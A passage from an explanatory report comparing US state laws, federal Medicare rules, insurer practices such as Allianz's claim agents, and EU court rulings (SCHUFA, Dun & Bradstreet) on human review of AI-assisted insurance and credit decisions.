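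Ruth's doctor would struggle to show that she considered all three in ten seconds. The act doesn't require a doctor to read every page, so it is less clear whether a careful doctor could rely on an AI summary. A summary might be enough if it included the physiotherapist's note, but without that note the doctor could not have considered Ruth's circumstances, even if she didn't know it was missing.

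The ban on delay is harder to apply. It seems to cover decisions to postpone care rather than time spent in a queue, because the same statute requires insurers to explain in writing any decision to "deny, delay, or modify" care. But a strict reader could still say that software delays care if it approves clear requests at once and queues the rest, since some patients then have to wait.

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026), in force since 11 June 2026, puts all three requirements in one subsection. AI may not be the "sole means" of denying, delaying or modifying care, only a licensed physician or other licensed health professional may deny a request, and that person must review the same three kinds of information as in California. Critics who quote only the "sole means" sentence therefore underrate the act. Algorithms may still approve requests.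 The act's sponsor, Senator Tina Orwall, slightly overstated it in the Washington Senate Democrats' *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law* (2026), where she argued that only physicians should have the power to deny care, because of their oath. The act also gives that power to other licensed health professionals.

The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) requires an insurer's medical director to "individually review the denial" and exercise "independent medical judgment" before the insurer denies a claim or a prior authorization as medically unnecessary. The director may not rely solely on recommendations "from any other source". The act never mentions AI, but this phrase covers an algorithm as well as a nurse's note or a list of codes. Signing denials in a batch would plainly not meet these requirements. One weakness is that the act requires the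 director to review "the denial" but doesn't mention the patient's records. A Louisiana bill is stricter because it requires the signature of a physician who "personally reviewed the medical record".

An earlier House version of Arizona's act would have banned the use of AI to deny care on medical grounds. It would also have made it unprofessional conduct for a clinician to deny a request without reviewing it individually, so doctors who signed denials in batches could have faced professional discipline. The final act includes neither provision, but the Arizona Medical Association's *Physicians Celebrate New Law to Regulate Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare, Medical Claims* (2025) still presents it as a landmark AI law.

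| State | Who must act | What that person must do | Does Ruth's ten-second denial comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | A clinical peer | Make the adverse determination | Probably |
| Georgia | A natural person, with a clinical peer participating | Conduct a utilization review | Possibly |
| Arizona | The insurer's medical director | Review the denial individually and use independent medical judgement | Probably not |
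| California | A licensed physician or other competent licensed professional | Review and consider the provider's recommendation, the history and the circumstances | No |
| Washington | A licensed physician or other licensed health professional | Review and consider the same three things | No |

States also differ on whether anyone outside the insurer should learn who made the decision. In California, a written denial to the patient's doctor must include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. Washington requires the notice to give the reviewer's credentials, board certifications and specialty, but not the reviewer's name. In Arizona, a 2025 law removed the medical director's duty to sign a written denial of prior authorization, according to an Arizona House of Representatives summary. ResourcePro's *Arizona Clarifies 2025 Health Insurance Denial Rules* reports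 that insurers must still keep internal records identifying the director. Regulators there can therefore find out who the director was, but patients may not be able to.

### Medicare Advantage: the patient's own circumstances

At 81, Ruth can't rely on these state laws, because federal standards displace them for Medicare Advantage plans. The federal rule also requires a clinician to review refusals. According to KFF, regulations from 2023 and guidance from 2024 bar a plan from deciding medical necessity with an algorithm that does not consider individual circumstances. Silverboard and colleagues add that the tool must consider the patient's condition and her physician's recommendations.

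A plan that ended Ruth's stay only because women of her age with her fracture usually go home on day 14 would break the rule. A tool that uses Ruth's own walking score to find similar patients is a harder case, because its estimate partly reflects her circumstances but is still an average of other people's recoveries. The rule doesn't specify how much individual detail is enough. The California and Washington laws have the same problem. They forbid a tool to base its determination "solely" on group data, and using a single fact about Ruth arguably meets that requirement. The professional reviewing the case has to make up for this gap. For example, Ruth may have become dizzy on a new drug, and a doctor who reads her chart can see that this matters even if the tool has no field for it.

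KFF also reports that the Trump administration did not finalise a 2024 proposal on bias and discrimination in Medicare Advantage plans' use of AI.

### WISeR: software review in traditional Medicare

The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model is a federal pilot in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Arizona and Washington have restricted how commercial insurers deny care, but state law does not govern the federal review that older residents in traditional Medicare go through.

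WISeR requires a licensed clinician to make any recommendation not to pay. Like the Illinois rule, this requirement concerns who decides more than what that person reads. But the clinician reviews requests for a contractor that earns a share of the savings when requests are denied.

The contractor loses its fee when a refusal is overturned, but this offsets the incentive only to the extent that people contest refusals. At the 2024 appeal and success rates for Medicare Advantage, the contractor would lose its fee on about 9 of every 100 refusals and keep it on the rest, including any wrong refusals that nobody challenged. It probably loses its fee more often in WISeR, because a doctor can resubmit a request without a formal appeal.

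The early drop in the use of the targeted services can't show whether the clinicians are a real check on the software, because some of it may come from doctors who stopped requesting those services. It would be more useful to know how often the clinicians reject the software's advice to deny coverage, and why. Outsiders have had trouble learning even how the tools work, and KFF notes that attempts to get information about them have led to litigation.

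### Denials and plans that the laws miss

Most of the state laws cover only denials based on medical necessity. If Ruth's insurer refuses to pay because her policy excludes a service, software may be able to issue that denial alone, even if it has misread the policy. This limit could matter for a system like Cigna's PxDx, since an insurer might call a mismatch between two codes a billing problem rather than a question of medical necessity. Washington's act applies only to prior authorization, while Arizona's also covers claims submitted after treatment.

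An Indiana law in force since July 2026 bars insurers from using AI as the sole basis for downcoding a claim (paying it under a cheaper code) unless a health professional has reviewed the medical record. Silverboard and colleagues report that the law also bars doctors and hospitals from submitting AI-prepared claims that no provider or billing professional has checked.

The biggest gap in these state laws is self-funded employer plans, in which the employer pays its workers' medical claims itself and usually hires an insurer to process them. A federal law, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), exempts these plans from most state insurance rules. According to KFF, most workers with employer coverage are in self-funded plans. Two people in the same state could therefore have cards from the same insurer, but only one of them would have the state's protection.

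Illinois tries to narrow the gap by applying its rules to companies that conduct utilization review for self-insured plans, though it exempts the plans themselves. The rules could reach a large administrator if the provision survives a challenge under ERISA, but KFF thinks ERISA would probably displace state AI laws on claims review. That would leave ERISA's own requirement of a "full and fair" review, and federal regulators have not yet explained what this means when software does the reviewing.

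Older federal rules for Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, require "an individual" with appropriate expertise to make a managed-care plan's decision to deny services. State laws add to this protection unevenly. Washington's legislature wants to extend its act to Medicaid managed-care organisations but has not yet done so, and California's provisions apply to such plans only to the extent that the state obtains any federal approval it needs.

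### Federal pre-emption and enforcement

Congress could override the state laws, but it had not done so as of KFF's May 2026 review. Republicans tried and failed to put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into the 2025 budget law. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended withholding federal AI funding from states with "burdensome" rules. In December, an executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, though such an order cannot itself repeal a state statute.

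The administration has since asked Congress for national standards that would pre-empt "cumbersome" state AI laws. The proposal would leave states their general powers to protect consumers and prevent fraud. It is still unclear whether a rule about insurance denials counts as AI regulation or as ordinary consumer protection.

A federal ban on state AI laws would be hard to apply to Arizona's statute, which requires a medical director to use independent judgement and doesn't mention AI. California's new subsection is more vulnerable. If it were struck down, the older rule about which "individual" may deny care would remain, and one could still argue that software is not an individual.

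Penalties, like duties, differ by state. The law firm Reed Smith (2024) warns that California insurers, and out-of-state insurers with California enrollees, could face civil and criminal penalties. In California, a wilful violation by a health plan is a crime. Illinois starts with a corrective action plan and can follow with a cease-and-desist order, while Arizona's enacted text sets no penalty of its own. Maryland instead requires insurers to report to the commissioner every quarter how many adverse decisions they made and whether AI was involved, and the commissioner can investigate a significant rise.

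KFF's clearest enforcement example is federal and did not necessarily involve AI. The Labor Department accused a large claims administrator of automatically denying claims in bulk, without judging medical necessity in each case. The settlement created a fund to compensate patients for improper denials. The case rested on ERISA's ordinary rules, so a regulator can sometimes act against mass denials without a new law about AI.

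### What insurers and critics argue

Insurers can reasonably argue that clinician review slows decisions. Washington gives them three calendar days, excluding holidays, to answer a standard electronic request and one day for an urgent one. If clinicians must read every file that is heading for refusal, including requests that meet none of the criteria, they have less time for the doubtful ones. Software also applies the same criteria to every file, whereas doctors get tired and two of them may disagree about Ruth. But this consistency helps only if the criteria are right, because the software will repeat any error in them for every patient like her.

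Insurers can also argue that they are already responsible for coverage decisions, whether a doctor or a program prepared them, and that patients can appeal. Many insurers pledged in 2025 to have medical professionals review denials that involve clinical issues. On this view, the new laws mostly write existing practice into statute.

According to the California Senate, SB 1120 had no opposition when it went to the Assembly, and Washington's act passed both chambers with no votes against it. This may reflect agreement that doctors should decide whether to deny coverage, but critics could also take it as a sign that insurers expected to comply without changing much, which is easiest where the law requires only that AI not act alone.

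A duty to read the file answers that criticism only if someone checks that the doctor read it. Washington's large insurers had to report by 1 October 2026 what percentage of their denials AI had "aided". The act doesn't define the word, so one insurer might count every denial where AI summarized the file and another only those where AI recommended the denial. Neither count would show whether a doctor had clicked to deny coverage after ten seconds. A regulator would need logs of which records the doctor opened and for how long, and a sample of the files to check whether the doctor should have approved coverage.

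## Home and motor claims: software agents that prepare the file

The state health laws depend on a clinician's judgement, but claims for a dented car or spoiled food do not require it. A claims handler decides such claims by comparing the facts with the policy, and software can now do most of that comparison. Allianz, a German insurance group, has one system in which a person approves every payment and another in which software pays simple claims by itself.

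### Project Nemo: seven agents and one handler

Project Nemo, which Allianz launched in Australia in July 2025, deals with claims for food that spoils when bad weather cuts off the power. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* puts the limit at AUD 500 and explains the system through a customer called Laura, who loses AUD 250 worth of food in a 20-hour power cut in Adelaide. Seven AI agents, programs that each carry out a task and pass on the result, prepare her file:

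- The planner agent starts the workflow.
- The cyber agent oversees it to keep her data secure.
- The coverage agent checks that her policy covers food spoilage in severe weather.
- The weather agent looks for a weather event that matches her claim.
- The fraud agent checks for signs of fraud.
- The payout agent works out the amount and reports it to the planner.
- The audit agent reviews the process and writes a summary of what the other agents decided.

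A person receives the summary and decides whether to pay. Maria Janssen, an executive at Allianz Services, says that payout decisions are never automated and that responsibility always rests with a claims professional.

As in Ruth Adler's file, the wording of the summary matters. If the nearest weather station is 30 kilometres from Laura's house and recorded no storm, "no matching weather event" would point the handler towards refusal, while "no storm at the nearest station, 30 km away" would prompt him to look for better data. According to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, potential rejections go to experienced handlers, and the company trains employees to challenge the AI's recommendations.

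Allianz reports large time savings, but its figures vary. In one account, these claims used to take four days or more because staff were busy with serious storm damage. In the other, they used to take about seven days and now take less than one. Janssen puts the reduction at 80%, which would shorten four days to about 19 hours and seven days to about 34 hours. In April 2026, Allianz Australia (2026) still described the system as "piloted" in Australia, with the "potential" to shorten processing.

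The agents finish in under five minutes, so Laura presumably spends most of the remaining hours waiting for a handler. If 2,000 people claim after one storm, reviewing each file for one minute takes 33 hours of staff time, and reviewing each for five minutes takes 167. Allianz can shorten the wait by adding handlers or by having them spend less time on each file. A shorter review may be sensible for an AUD 250 claim, but it makes the approval a weaker check.

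Managers also use dashboards to compare the agents' output with the final outcomes and catch errors early. This works only if handlers form their own view. If they accept nearly every recommendation, the output and the outcomes will match whether or not the recommendations are right.

In 2024, Allianz introduced a different kind of tool, Insurance Copilot, for car claims in Austria. The company describes it as an assistant that adjusters can question about a complex case. Because adjusters choose what to ask, they are less likely to start from the software's conclusion, but they may miss a problem they never thought to ask about.

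### Claims that software pays by itself

Allianz processed 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims fully automatically in 2025. A customer uploads the vet's invoice, software extracts the text, and AI models check fields such as the date and policy number against the policy data. If the system is uncertain, a person takes over. For simple claims, the money arrives within a few hours.

Janssen calls keeping a human in the loop a core principle of all Allianz's AI applications. The pet system meets that principle only under a loose definition, which Allianz uses elsewhere, where designated people monitor the AI and can step in to correct it. Under this definition, nobody has to look at a particular claim, so a customer who reads that an insurer keeps "a human in the loop" can't tell whether a person will see her file.

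Sending only uncertain cases to staff also misses mistakes that the software makes with high confidence. If it misreads a €480 bill as €180, the customer receives €300 too little, although nobody has formally refused her claim. She will probably notice and complain, but she may keep quiet if the software misreads €180 as €480. Allianz can correct either mistake with a bank transfer, whereas no later payment gives Ruth Adler back the weeks of physiotherapy she missed. The ease of correcting mistakes is the best argument for automating small claims, but it gets weaker as the sums grow, because a family whose house has burned down can't easily wait months for a corrected payment.

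### What a fraud flag does before anyone decides

Suppose Nemo's fraud agent flags Laura's claim because she also claimed for spoiled food last summer. Her file now goes to an experienced handler, and the first thing he learns about her is that she may be dishonest. He asks for receipts, but she threw the food away, and few people keep grocery receipts. If she gives up, the insurer never refuses her claim, so it has no denial to count and she gets no letter giving reasons she could dispute.

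The handler could also easily give the flag too much weight. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 of 1,000 claims are fraudulent, and a tool flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones. It flags 18 fraudulent claims and 49 honest ones, so almost three-quarters of the flagged claims are honest. Any tool that looks for something rare has this problem. A flag is therefore a poor reason to refuse a claim, but it is still a good reason to check one, since a handler who checks the 67 flagged files can find 18 of the 20 frauds.

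A flag can do serious harm even when there is no claim. *How Policyholders Can Press For Narrower AI Exclusions* (Crawford, 2026) describes an agreement that Pennsylvania's attorney general announced with the motor insurer GEICO in May 2026. GEICO had used an AI tool to select a new policyholder for further underwriting review, a closer look at whether to insure them. The review led GEICO to cancel the policy without adequate notice, so the policyholder was uninsured without knowing it. A law about who may deny claims would not have helped, because nobody had made a claim, and the policyholder needed proper notice whether a person or software had decided to cancel.

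### The model bulletin: the insurer answers for the software

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which American state insurance regulators agree on common standards, takes a different approach from the health laws. Its model bulletin, adopted in December 2023 (NAIC, 2023), covers "decisions or actions impacting consumers" that AI makes or supports. Such decisions and actions must comply with the same insurance laws as any others, including those on unfair trade practices and, according to *NAIC AI Model Bulletin Guides Ethical AI Use in Insurance Industry*, claims settlement.

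Under the bulletin, NAIC expects each insurer to have a written programme for governing its AI, in proportion to the risk. The bulletin does not require a person to decide each case, and its phrase "made or supported" suggests that the drafters expected AI to make some decisions alone. It takes effect in a state when that state's insurance department issues it. Wisconsin's Office of the Commissioner of Insurance issued it in March 2025 as *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Insurance*. By May of that year, 24 states had adopted it, according to Mondaq's *The Implications and Scope of the NAIC Model Bulletin*.

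If software misreads a policy and denies a claim for a hail-damaged roof, the insurer is as responsible for the mistake as if an employee had made it. But the homeowner can't insist that a person look at the claim first. Because the bulletin refers to "actions", it would apply to approvals and low offers as well as denials, and it plausibly covers the fraud flag on Laura's claim.

The Florida House of Representatives' *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials* (2026), a staff analysis of a bill, cites NAIC surveys in which 88% of 193 motor insurers and 70% of 194 home insurers said they already used AI or planned to. In claims, they reported using it to analyse accident photographs, estimate settlement values and detect fraud. The analysis takes these figures from an NAIC page dated January 2025, so the surveys are older than Nemo.

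In 2026, WSB-TV's *Lawmakers want to limit how health insurance companies use AI* reported on an NAIC survey of 93 large health insurers. Of these, 43% used or planned to use AI to adjudicate claims, and 26% to determine benefits. These percentages don't show that health insurers lag behind motor and home insurers, because each concerns one task, while the motor and home percentages include AI for any purpose. None of the surveys shows how often a person changed the software's answer.

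### Florida: a human decision, and an independent one

At a Florida hearing in October 2025, a representative of mutual insurers argued that existing law was enough because it forbids AI to do anything it forbids an insurer's staff to do. Hillary Cassel, a state representative and a lawyer for policyholders, asked which Florida law stops an insurer from making AI the sole basis for a denial. WUSF's *Florida lawmakers ponder AI in insurance* (2025) reports the exchange. A wrongful denial is unlawful whether a person or software makes it, but software alone can lawfully make a correct denial unless a law requires a human to decide. According to the staff analysis, Florida's Insurance Code does not currently regulate insurers' use of AI.

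Cassel's bill, HB 527, would have created such a rule for most insurers, including those that cover homes and cars. The version that the House passed is the Florida House of Representatives' *An act relating to mandatory human reviews of insurance claim denials* (2026). It let AI recommend a denial, but only a "qualified human professional", a person with legal authority to adjust or deny the claim, could deny it or reduce the payment. If AI had assisted, that person first had to:

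- analyse the facts and the policy independently of the AI
- review the accuracy of the AI's output
- determine that the claim was not payable, or that the payment should be lower

The first duty is stricter than most of the health laws. A Florida handler could not have refused a claim like Laura's based on the audit agent's summary alone. He would have had to read her claim and policy, and probably check the weather himself.

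Insurers would also have had to record the date and time of each decision. A regulator who found that one handler had refused 50 claims within a minute would know that the handler had not analysed them. The record would be less help in detecting a handler who spent ten minutes on each file and simply agreed with the software every time.

The bill became weaker as it moved through the House. Insurance Journal (2025) describes a requirement to identify the "human professional who made the decision". In the final House text, the insurer keeps that name on file, and the denial letter gives contact details and a unique identifier instead. The homeowner would have had someone to contact, but only the insurer and the regulator would have known who made the decision.

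The final House text of the bill also dropped algorithms and covers only AI and machine learning systems. The draft that a House subcommittee approved in December 2025 had included any "algorithm", which the staff analysis describes as a specified mathematical process that uses rules. Without that term, an insurer with a simple rule-matching tool could have argued that the duty of independent analysis did not apply to it. Cigna already says that PxDx involves no AI. A person would still have had to make the denial, because that requirement applied whether or not the insurer used AI.

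Insurance groups opposed the bill, while groups representing hospitals and doctors supported it, according to WUSF (2025). AIF, a Florida business lobby, argued in its *Daily Legislative Brief from March 5, 2026* (2026) that the extra documentation, disclosure and manual review would reduce the efficiency expected from AI, slow claims down and raise costs. This objection is weak for claims paid in full, since software could still have approved those alone. It is stronger for partial payments, which the bill would also have required a human to decide. These are presumably common in home insurance, where a policy may cover the roof but not the fence.

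CBS News reported that Florida's insurance commissioner, Michael Yaworsky, wanted insurers to disclose their use of AI, audit it and have an expert who understands the system, but did not go as far as the bill. A company could satisfy his call for an expert with one specialist who oversees the software and never looks at an individual claim.

The Florida House passed HB 527 by 108 votes to 0 on 5 March 2026. The bill died in the Senate Rules Committee eight days later (Florida Senate, *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials*, 2026). A companion Senate bill died in another committee the same day.

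### New Jersey: only the final denial

New Jersey's Assembly Bill 5494 would require less. Introduced by Assemblyman Chris Tully on 14 September 2026, it would bar motor, home and flood insurers from letting AI make the final decision to deny a claim. CollisionWeek's *New Jersey Bill Would Bar Insurers from Using AI* (2026) stresses that the ban would not apply to other parts of the claims process. On 16 September, the bill was still with the Assembly's science and technology committee and had no other sponsor.

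The Florida bill's ban is so narrow that it would hardly slow an insurer down, which answers most of AIF's objection. An insurer could still let software flag the claim, rank the evidence and recommend refusal before a person clicks "deny". The ban might also not cover a very low offer, if the insurer can say that it accepted the claim and only disagreed about the amount.

The penalty is up to $5,000 for each violation. That is a strong deterrent against wrongly denying a $250 claim, but it is small compared with the $300,000 an insurer might save by wrongly refusing to pay for a burned house. The penalties add up if an insurer automates many denials, because 1,000 violations could cost up to $5 million.

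### What an AI developer requires of its customers

An insurer that builds its system on another company's model also has to follow that company's terms. For uses that carry an elevated risk of harm to individuals, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, additionally requires customers to keep a human in the loop and disclose that they use AI. Its *Updating our usage policy* includes healthcare decisions in this group, and its *Usage policy update* lists legal, financial and employment uses.

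Anthropic's phrase is stricter than Allianz's. Armilla AI's *Evolving Generative AI Usage Policies Create New Uncertainties for Insurers* quotes an earlier version of the policy, which required a qualified professional to review the content or decision "prior to dissemination or finalization". Armilla objects that this seems to cover every decision, however certain the system is, and so rules out the usual practice of sending only doubtful cases to staff. Under that wording, an insurer could not use Claude to run a system like the German one for pet claims, where about half the files get no human review. Allianz has a partnership with Anthropic, but its accounts of Nemo and the pet system don't name the underlying models.

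Anthropic has since clarified that the requirements apply only when a model's output is consumer-facing, not to interactions between businesses. If a bank used Claude to refuse a loan and email the applicant, a qualified person would presumably have to review the refusal first, even though United States law allows software to refuse the loan on its own. If Claude only summarised the application for a loan officer, the requirement would probably not apply, because the output would go to an employee. The terms therefore cover the letter that Ruth receives, but probably not the summary her doctor reads, which leaves out her physiotherapist's note.

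Anthropic monitors how customers use its models and enforces the policy itself. Ruth and Laura are not parties to that contract, so they probably couldn't rely on it in a dispute with their insurers. An insurer that finds the terms too strict can also switch to another developer's model, but it can't opt out of a state's insurance law.

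## The SCHUFA ruling: when a credit score is itself the decision

Under European Union law, a company that only prepares a case can count as the one that decides it. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled this way on 7 December 2023 in a dispute over SCHUFA, a private German company that sells other businesses information about people's creditworthiness.

According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough outline of its method but, citing trade secrecy, would not reveal which facts went into the score or how much each counted. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers decided whether to enter into contracts.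 The data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint, so she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the law.

SCHUFA predicts whether someone will repay by putting them in a group of people with similar characteristics and looking at how that group has behaved. *To Score Is to Decide*, Nathan Genicot's 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, gives OQ's score as 85.96%. At face value, this means about 86 of every 100 people like her would repay. Refusing them all can still make commercial sense. Suppose a bank lends €1,000 to each of those 100 people for a year at 8% interest. It earns €6,880 from the 86 who repay and loses up to €14,000 on the other 14. Most people in a refused group may therefore be good borrowers, and each has reason to ask why SCHUFA put them there.

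### What Article 22 forbids

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts solely automated decisions. It applies if there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects for the person or affects them "similarly significantly". Automated processing includes profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate things like someone's health, finances or reliability. The article is worded as a right, but the Court treats it as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

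There are three exceptions. An organisation may make such a decision if:

- the decision is necessary for a contract between the person and a data controller, meaning an organisation that determines why and how to use personal data
- EU or national law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards
- the person has explicitly consented

Even then, the person can give their own view, contest the outcome and have a human look at the case. Such a decision may use health data and other sensitive data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

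California requires a clinician to act before an insurer denies care. Article 22's exceptions allow a lender to refuse an application by software first and have a person review it only if the applicant asks. This is much cheaper for a lender with thousands of applications, but it protects only people who know about the right to human review and have the energy to use it. Most Medicare Advantage patients never appeal a denial, and the same may be true of refused borrowers.

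### How scoring became a decision

The Court rejected SCHUFA's claim that it only did preparatory work, which would have meant that Article 22 did not apply to it. The Court examined the article's conditions one by one.

The GDPR doesn't define "decision". But a recital, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the regulation, says that a decision "may include a measure" affecting a person. The Court therefore concluded that the term was broad enough to cover the result of a credit calculation.

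The Court dealt with the automation condition in one paragraph. SCHUFA's scoring is profiling, and the Wiesbaden court had already described it as automated in its question. The Court looked only at how SCHUFA produced the score, so the scoring was still automated even if a loan officer read the score later.

The last condition, a significant effect, depended on what lenders did with the score. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score leads to refusal "in almost all cases". The Court concluded from this that the score itself significantly affected the applicant. Genicot points out that the judges seem to have swapped two of the conditions. Whether a score determines if the borrower gets the loan seems to be a question about who decided, but the judges treated it as a question about effects.

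The Court then considered what would happen if SCHUFA won. OQ could not get an explanation from SCHUFA, because only companies that make automated decisions have to give one. She could ask the bank, but the bank generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. With the work split between them, neither company would have both the duty and the knowledge to explain. The Court called this a gap in legal protection and saw a risk that companies would use it to circumvent Article 22.

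The court therefore held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it automatically scores a person and a third party "draws strongly" on that score to enter into, carry out or end a contract with that person.

Under the ruling, Article 22 prohibits SCHUFA's scoring only if no exception applies, and the Court left the Wiesbaden court to check whether a German statute on scoring provides one. The Wiesbaden judges seriously doubted that it did, since it regulates how businesses use scores but not how scores are created. Boardman and Lölfing, in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, think one could also argue for the contract exception. They are more sceptical about consent, because people don't consent freely if refusing will probably leave them worse off.

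### Two lenders who buy the same score

Suppose two lenders buy the same score, and each receives 1,000 applications from people who score poorly. Lender A refuses 980 of them, or 98%. Lender B refuses 600, or 60%. (Both lenders are invented.)

The ruling almost certainly covers the scores sold to lender A, because 98% is "almost all cases". Lender B is much harder to classify. A low score hurts an applicant there, but 400 people with low scores still got their loans. The Court gave no percentage at which a lender starts to draw strongly on a score. It didn't need to, because the facts it received from the Wiesbaden court were at the extreme end of reliance on the score.

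A refusal rate is also only indirect evidence of reliance. Lender A's staff might have read every file and found unpaid debts in 980 of them, so they could have refused nearly all the same people without seeing a score. Lender B's computer might refuse every low scorer who has no guarantor. If 400 applicants had one, the other 600 would have been refused without anyone considering their cases. A fairer test would be to remove the score from a sample of files, have staff decide them again and count how many outcomes change. The ruling doesn't require this, and few lenders would volunteer for it.

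It is also unclear whether a court should look at a lender's general practice or at one applicant's case. The Advocate General, who advises the Court before it rules, had proposed a test in which the lender draws strongly on the score "in accordance with consistent practice", as quoted in Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, an analysis by British barristers. The Court's answer omits those words. If general practice counts, an applicant whom a lender refused after an unusually careful review could still argue that her score was a decision, but she probably couldn't if the court looks only at her case.

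The same score can thus be a decision when sold to one lender and mere information when sold to another. Verfassungsblog notes that SCHUFA has to inform people about automated decisions before it knows how a buyer will use the score. Landlords, employers and insurers may use scores too. Genicot suggests treating every score from a credit agency as a decision. That would be easier to apply, but it would also extend the prohibition to scores that hardly influence anyone.

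The Wiesbaden court's finding concerned refusals, but Article 22 also covers favourable decisions, and a loan contract has legal effects. If a lender approves nearly everyone above a certain score, the Court of Justice's reasoning seems to make that score a decision too. This matters for a borrower who gets a loan she can't repay, although she is unlikely to seek a remedy in data protection law.

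### A legal conclusion that rests on a factual finding

Boardman and Lölfing, lawyers at Bird & Bird, say the ruling starts from a "questionable premise". In their experience, credit agencies typically tell lenders in their contracts not to base a decision on the score alone. If lenders comply, a poor score doesn't determine their decision, and the Court's conclusion doesn't follow.

They are right that the ruling depends almost entirely on the finding. The Court of Justice interprets EU law and leaves the dispute to the national court, so it accepted the Wiesbaden court's claim about "almost all cases" without testing it. Their evidence is weak, though, because a contract shows only what a lender promised to do, and lenders can break that promise without anyone at SCHUFA noticing. UnitedHealth's rule that care coordinators may not deny care is similarly weak evidence of what happened to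 patients.

A wrong premise would also matter less than they suggest. The holding applies only where a third party draws strongly on the score. If a particular lender doesn't, the holding doesn't cover that lender's scores, but it remains valid for everyone else. Proving how strongly a lender draws on the score is a more serious problem, because OQ knows about only one refusal. The lender has the figures for all its applicants, but her dispute is with SCHUFA, which may not have them either. SCHUFA also has little reason to ask for them, since a high refusal rate would bring it under Article 22.

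### Could an AI-written case summary count as a decision?

Commentators disagree about how far the ruling extends beyond credit scores. Hamburg's data protection authority interpreted it as applying to AI-based decision systems more generally. Boardman and Lölfing call such claims an overstatement, but accept that the ruling could affect other companies that provide "critical decision-making support". Cloisters would extend the reasoning to suppliers of advisory scores in other fields, such as scores that determine whether someone can get health insurance.

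Suppose a software company's program analyzes a loan applicant's bank statements and sends the lender this summary: "Income irregular since March. Three returned payments. Spending exceeds income in four of six months." The summary contains no score or recommendation, but the broad meaning of "decision" could still cover it, because it evaluates the applicant's finances and no person wrote it. A list of transactions with no evaluation would be less likely to qualify.

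It is hard to show that the lender draws strongly on the summary. With a score, one can count how many people below a given number were refused, but a summary has no such number. An officer who reads only the summary depends on it for everything she knows about the applicant, but she still has to judge whether irregular income matters for this loan, and two officers might disagree. A neutral summary therefore probably isn't a decision under the ruling as it stands.

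The argument changes if the paragraph also includes the line "Recommendation: refuse", because one can then count how often officers follow the advice. If they do so in 98% of cases, it is hard to see why a rule that applies to a recommendation expressed as a percentage should not apply to one in words. A label such as "high risk" would also be close to a score. A supplier could leave out the label and write summaries that make refusal look routine, which would influence the officer in much the same way but give the applicant far less evidence.

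The Court also stressed a gap in protection, since three parties were involved and the one that could explain the score owed no explanation. If a bank runs the software itself, or a supplier merely processes data on the bank's instructions, the bank is responsible for the whole process and can't shift that responsibility to another company. This weakens the Court's reason for treating the preparation stage as the decision. A court would then more likely ask whether a person was meaningfully involved in the bank's own decision.

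European law would be stricter about a file like Ruth Adler's because it consists largely of health data. If her insurer's software recommended ending her stay and that recommendation counted as a decision, the insurer could not rely on the exception for contracts alone. It would need her explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

### The regulators' test of meaningful human involvement

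The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of European data protection regulators, adopted guidelines on automated decisions in 2017 and revised them in 2018, years before the SCHUFA ruling. Under these guidelines, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by inventing human involvement. If an employee routinely applies the software's result without any actual influence on it, the decision is still solely automated. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome, and should consider all the relevant data.

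Ruth's doctor would fail this test because she never saw the physiotherapist's note. The test is closer to California's law than to Illinois's, but it doesn't specify how long a review should take.

This test applies to how the lender handles the case, while the SCHUFA ruling applies to the score, so they can lead to different results for the same refusal. A loan officer at a bank might spend ten minutes on each file and overrule the score when she sees a good reason, which happens in 20 of 1,000 cases. Her review is arguably meaningful, which would take the bank's refusal outside Article 22. But the bank still follows the score in 98% of cases, so the score may itself be a decision by SCHUFA. A rejected applicant could then demand an explanation from SCHUFA, despite having no Article 22 claim against the bank.

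Cloisters go further and read the ruling as applying Article 22 whenever automated information "significantly influences" a decision. That reading would cover almost any useful software. The Court used stricter terms, referring to strong reliance on the score and its "determining role" in granting credit.

### What a refused applicant can find out

The right to an explanation that OQ wanted was vague until February 2025, when the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on another refusal in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had found her insufficiently creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The score it sent her suggested very good credit standing, which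 was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

An Austrian court had ordered the company in 2019 to give CK a proper explanation, but didn't say what that had to include. When CK tried to enforce the order, a Vienna court appointed an expert, who wanted the company to disclose the data it had used, its mathematical formula, the value it had given CK on each factor and the ranges of data that earned the same value. The expert also wanted a list of other people's scores from the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check her result.

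The Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The word "actually" matters because an accurate description of some standard method would not explain why the real result differed from the one she received. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be enough.

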